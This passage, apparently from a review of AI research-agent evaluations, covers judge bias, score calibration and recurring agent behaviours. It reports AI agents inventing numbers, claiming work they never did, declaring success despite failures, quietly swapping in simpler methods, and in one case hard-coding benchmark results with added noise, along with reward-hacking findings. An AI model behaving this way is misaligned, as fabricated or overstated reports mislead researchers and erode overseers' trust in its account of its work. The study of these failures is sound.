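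GPT-5.6 Sol might also have benefited, since OpenAI developed both it and the judge. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text. It paired judges based on Qwen with other Qwen-based models, and nine of the 12 pairings showed a preference. If each pairing were a coin toss, nine or more would show a preference about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

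Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human experts only on papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers fairly. The test with two judges measured only how consistent each judge was, but the same grades could be broken down by author to check whether either judge favoured particular agents.

A slight bias might not explain a lead as large as GPT-6 Astra's, but the all-or-nothing rule can magnify that bias. With 20 independent items, raising each item's pass rate from 95% to 98% raises the share of clean papers from 36% to 67%.

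### Making scores more comparable

When a benchmark changes its judge, its organisers can have the new judge regrade the old papers. Suppose the old judge gave last year's papers an average of 5.0 and the new judge gives this year's an average of 5.5, an apparent improvement of 0.5 points. If the new judge gives last year's papers only 4.2, the improvement on the new judge's scores is 1.3 points.

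Regrading is fairly quick. For the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*, agents worked about 1,943 hours in total and grading took 63. But organisers can only regrade runs whose code and logs they kept, and older runs may lack records that a newer rubric requires. The new judge may also score the style of newer models higher, especially models from its own family, which would exaggerate progress.

If the old papers are unavailable, organisers can include the same anchor papers in every evaluation. An anchor's quality does not change, so a higher score for it means the judge has become more generous. Correcting the other scores by the same amount assumes that the judge is equally generous to human and AI papers. The judge also has to be able to tell better anchors from worse ones. The Stanford tool used in ResearchArena barely separated accepted human papers from rejected ones, so its scores would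 be hard to calibrate this way.

If organisers fix the questions, all agents study the same ones, but organisers can no longer test whether agents choose good questions. Fixed questions also lose their value once answers appear online. To judge novelty, organisers can set a literature date and ask every judge to consider only earlier work. A person or a search tool can apply this limit fairly well, but a model trained on later papers may rate an idea from that time as obvious because it can't separate what it learned from earlier papers from what it learned from later ones.

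Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model's preferences but does not remove errors the judges share. Organisers can also stop models from grading their own papers, as Project APE does. This creates a smaller problem because different panels then grade different entrants. Suppose judges X, Y and Z all have papers in the competition, every paper deserves a 6, and X marks one point too low. Y and Z give X's papers an average of 6, but X and Z give Y's papers an average of 5.5, so X gains half a point over Y by being strict. Organisers can correct for this by estimating how generous each judge is, if the judges have graded enough of the same papers.

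Reporting each quality separately would let readers apply their own weights. *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks*, a blog post on the evaluation of AI scientists, recommends scorecards that cover qualities such as correctness, novelty, cost and reproducibility. According to the post, developers currently use measures that can't be converted into one another. The chemistry agent ChemCrow, for example, had 14 tasks, apparently with one test case each. For Kosmos, another system, experts checked 102 claims from three reports and found evidence for 79.4% of them. Other developers reported ratings, costs or lines of code. The post argues that researchers should agree on a minimum set of measures to report.

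Without such an agreement, a longer scorecard gives developers more results to choose from when they advertise a system. The measures may also overlap more than they appear to. In the execution study, Si and colleagues found that reviewers' overall scores correlated closely with all their other scores, so several high scores could partly reflect one good impression.

### Should there be a single score?

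Some decisions require a single score. A conference has to accept or reject a paper, a laboratory with money for one more project has to choose an idea, and developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning need a reward. Progress over several years is also easier to follow with one consistent score than with six that move in different directions. If evaluators don't combine the qualities into one score, readers will do it themselves, usually without stating their weights.

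Two agents can get the same combined score for very different reasons, and a rising score does not show what has improved. Developers may also raise it by working on whichever quality is easiest to improve, such as clear writing. If the combination is very strict, the score may not rise even when agents improve. The main measure of *Into the Unknown*, for example, gives credit only to papers that meet every one of the benchmark's requirements. No paper did, so every agent scored zero, and the measure could not yet show progress even if agents became much more honest.

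A reasonable compromise is to treat fabrication as disqualifying, publish each remaining quality, and add a combined score whose formula the organisers fixed before grading. They can also report how far the weights could change before the ranking did. In the invented example, let *w* be the weight on correctness and divide the rest equally between novelty and significance. The scores are then

A: 9*w* + 4.5(1 − *w*) = 4.5 + 4.5*w*

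B: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

A and B tie when *w*, the weight on correctness, is 3/7, or about 43%. B leads when all three qualities count equally, but giving correctness half the weight puts A ahead.

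## How agents behaved across the cases, 2024 to 2026

Scores from different evaluations are hard to compare, but many of the researchers also described how their agents behaved. These descriptions show which behaviors recur in studies by separate teams and which have appeared only once.

### Two tests of earlier systems

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the 2024 version of The AI Scientist in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran it with GPT-4o and asked for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. One that ran improved accuracy but used more computing power, although it was meant to save energy. The system also classified micro-batching, a well-established training technique, as a new idea. Several of the papers it wrote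 contained invented numbers, and some had placeholder text instead of conclusions.

A year later, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) described four attempts to produce a paper with as little scaffolding as possible. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the research, and Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Three of the four projects failed. The fourth tested whether a technique for detecting hallucinations could also detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. The technique worked poorly, and Agents4Science, the conference for AI-led papers, accepted the paper explaining why.

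In one of the failed projects, the agent was supposed to combine two published methods for planning in a simulated world. Training hit a time limit after only 1% of the steps, so the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one. It described the replacement as more efficient and in line with current research. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and it occurred in all three failed projects. People stopped most of the failed experiments, so the study provides little evidence about whether the agents could have recovered.

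### Patterns that recur

| Study | Models and date | Engineering | Early commitment | Self-checking | Reduced scope | Overstated reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues | GPT-4o, February 2025 | 5 of 12 experiments failed | Not reported | Left placeholder text in papers | Not reported | Invented numbers in several papers |
| MLR-Bench | Claude Code, 2025 | Many failed runs | Not reported | Not reported | Used synthetic data instead of planned experiments | Invented results in 8 of 10 tasks |
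| Trehan and Chopra | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, January 2026 | 1 of 4 projects finished | Not reported | Declared success despite obvious failures | Switched to simpler methods | Drafts made overoptimistic claims |
| ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, 2026 | Completed all 117 papers | Not reported | Spent very little time on revision | 28 of 117 papers departed from the plan | 44 of 117 contradicted their files on both results and settings |
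| Shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Completed all of it | Dropped ambitious aims within ten hours | Found faults but rarely fixed them | Narrowed their claims openly | Sweeping conclusions, but no significant reward hacking |
| *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues | Nine models, autumn 2026 | Not scored separately | Rarely backtracked | Judged their own work too leniently | Narrowed the task themselves | 114 of 135 failed the integrity check |

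Overstated reports are the best-supported pattern, appearing in all six studies. Reduced scope appears in five, and agents sometimes disclosed it. The evidence for early commitment is weaker and comes mainly from the last two studies and Anthropic's 2025 auditing agent, which fixated on its first hypotheses. It may have gone unnoticed in the other studies, because detecting it requires reading long trajectories closely.

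The agents' self-checking was weak in several ways. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' reviewers found serious faults, but the agents responded by adding caveats. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents' own checks were too lenient. They often stopped before their submissions were complete, so Lee and colleagues relaunched them up to five times and had them assess what was missing. A relaunch helps only if the agent recognises that its work is incomplete, so more rounds of self-review would not fix every case.

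Separate teams ran the studies, but all except the first study used Claude models, so some of the recurring habits could be specific to that family. Overstating results is not, because Codex and Kimi Code also did it in ResearchArena, and Kimi Code did it most often.

### Patterns found in one study

Some habits appear in only one study, often because no other team looked for them. The hidden pitfalls study, which tested two older systems, provides the clearest evidence that agents select results by their test scores. Misjudging the budget was a major problem only in the shadow evaluations, where two agents left most of their money unspent and a third ran short.

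Trehan and Chopra also found that agents fell back on familiar tools despite instructions to use others. For example, Claude Code kept using an outdated command for its cloud computing service even though it had the current documentation. ResearchArena provides weak evidence of the same habit, since all three of its agents wrote their experiments in Python and shell scripts, even for operating system design, where C would be more usual. But this may have been good judgement, because Python is a reasonable choice for quick experiments.

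ResearchArena's agents also tended to write different kinds of papers. Zhang and colleagues classified 87% of Codex's papers as empirical studies, while 79% of Kimi Code's proposed a new method. Each model ran in a different scaffold, so the difference could come from either the model or the scaffold.

Trehan and Chopra describe something similar to the instruction drift in the shadow evaluations. As their projects grew, agents lost track of settings they had already chosen. When writing papers, the agents relied on recent files rather than the original idea, so the papers listed experiments with no clear motivation. The personas paper in the shadow evaluations was also hard to follow, though crashes had repeatedly erased part of that agent's working context.

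### Why the findings on honesty seem to conflict

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their two main runs, but 84% of the papers in *Into the Unknown* failed its integrity check. If both studies were measuring the same thing, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because two papers picked at random from *Into the Unknown* would both pass only about 2% of the time.

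A difference between models doesn't explain the conflict either. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both papers in the main shadow evaluations and was also one of the nine models in *Into the Unknown*, where none of its 15 papers passed. But the shadow evaluations used OpenClaw as the scaffold, while Lee and colleagues ran Claude in Anthropic's own software.

Much of the gap comes from the studies' different definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion, while Lee and colleagues looked for any fault that made a paper untrustworthy, whatever its cause. An agent that accidentally copies a number from the wrong run could pass the first test and fail the second. Lee and colleagues describe the failing papers as "not honest", but a mismatch between a paper and its records does not show that the agent meant to deceive.

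Their standard was also much stricter, since a single failed item was enough to fail a paper. The problem is still not trivial, because one of the most common faults was claiming work that the agent had never done. This would count as reward hacking under the narrower definition if it made the conclusion more attractive.

The tasks may have mattered too. In *Into the Unknown*, the instructions listed what a successful paper had to establish and deliver, so an agent that fell short could appear successful only by overstating its work. In the shadow evaluations, the agent could choose a smaller claim or report a negative result. Its instructions also required it to check its subagents, and it caught all five cases in which they invented or misreported results. Without that check, some might have ended up in the papers. But the agents in *Into the Unknown* knew that every number had to match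 a log entry, so a lack of instructions does not explain their failures.

Finally, the grading differed. People spent over a hundred hours on the logs of a few shadow evaluations and may have overlooked small mismatches. GPT-6 Astra checked each of the 135 papers against a detailed rubric, and may have reported mismatches that weren't there.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Agents often write papers that their own records do not support, but most of these failures are not known to be deliberate. Agents do sometimes fabricate results. Kimi Code, for example, stored benchmark results in its program and added random noise. Two shadow evaluations are too few to estimate how often this happens. Researchers could test the explanation by applying an integrity rubric to the personas agent's paper and code, which are public.

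### Newer models or different tests?

In 2025, coding errors stopped five of twelve experiments, and by July 2026 agents were completing all the engineering for a six-day project. The later agents also had better tools, more time and far more chances to fix their code, so the table doesn't show how much of the change came from the agents themselves. Comparisons on the same test are a more reliable measure of improvement.

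In 2024, agents failed most of the engineering tasks on the hard version of CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can rerun published code. By 2026, they had largely solved that version.

There is also some evidence that newer models have better integrity. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 produced no clean papers in 45 attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 produced four in 15. If all 60 attempts had been equally likely to produce a clean paper, all four clean papers would have come from Opus 5.5 about 0.3% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the models answered the same 15 questions and the comparison was chosen after seeing the results. OpenAI's count of clean papers rose from six for GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra was also the judge.

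Differences between developers can be as large as those between generations. In ResearchArena, both the results and the settings contradicted the files in two of Codex's 39 papers, compared with 30 of Kimi Code's. Comparing an old Claude result with a new Codex result would therefore mix the effect of the developer with the effect of the date.

It is harder to tell whether research judgement has improved. The shadow evaluations used two models from the same summer, and both failed in similar ways. Claude Opus 5.5 has since outperformed human experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal, but that test supplies the problem and limits the problem's size.

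### Progress inside AI companies

AI companies report rapid progress on research tasks during the same period. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for systems that serve finished models. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a 29% success rate for building environments to train and evaluate models.

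Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving code, and the success rates stay at 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate rises from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The increase could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers delegate harder tasks as they come to trust them.

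People still supplied most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers said that agents lacked research taste and produced poor work that needed close checking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's September data, agents were used more at every stage of research but rarely for high-level planning.

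OpenAI's researchers also spend far more on agents than most evaluations allow. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of model calls a day in October, while the shadow evaluations allowed $3,000 for six days. A larger budget might help, but the Claude agents in that study did not use the money they had.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's data and staff for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty, but is confident that faster growth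 in training compute was not the cause.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement. A blog summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes every developer's models. Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

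Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Does AI development need open-ended judgement?

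One reading of this evidence is that open-ended judgement still limits automation. Agents write code and run experiments quickly, but people choose the direction, notice when a result is wrong and decide what to try next. By Amdahl's law, if these decisions make up 30% of the work and AI cannot speed them up, the overall pace cannot exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 times the original, however fast everything else becomes.

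If this reading is right, the acceleration will level off unless agents get better at open-ended research. Before that happens, researchers would spend a growing share of their time choosing projects and checking agents' work, and adding more agents would help less and less.

The other reading is that much of AI development does not need this kind of judgement. Developers can improve a model by cleaning data, fixing training runs, writing faster code and testing many small changes against a known measure. If such work makes up 90% of development, automating it could make development at most ten times faster. On this reading, progress will keep accelerating even if agents' papers continue to fail shadow evaluations.

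METR's estimate somewhat supports the second reading, since Anthropic's pace apparently doubled while agents were still failing open-ended tests. But a doubling is also compatible with the first reading. Under Amdahl's law, AI could double the pace by making three-quarters of the work three times faster while people still made the important decisions. The law is only a rough guide, because progress also depends on computing power and can slow as easy improvements run out.

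The index alone cannot separate the two readings, because it mainly measures well-defined tasks, on which both predict progress. Evaluators could repeat the shadow evaluations with each new generation of models, using unpublished questions, and compare the results with the pace of development inside the companies. The second reading would gain support if that pace rose well beyond a doubling while the papers stayed as weak as in July 2026. The first would look more likely if the pace rose only when the papers improved.
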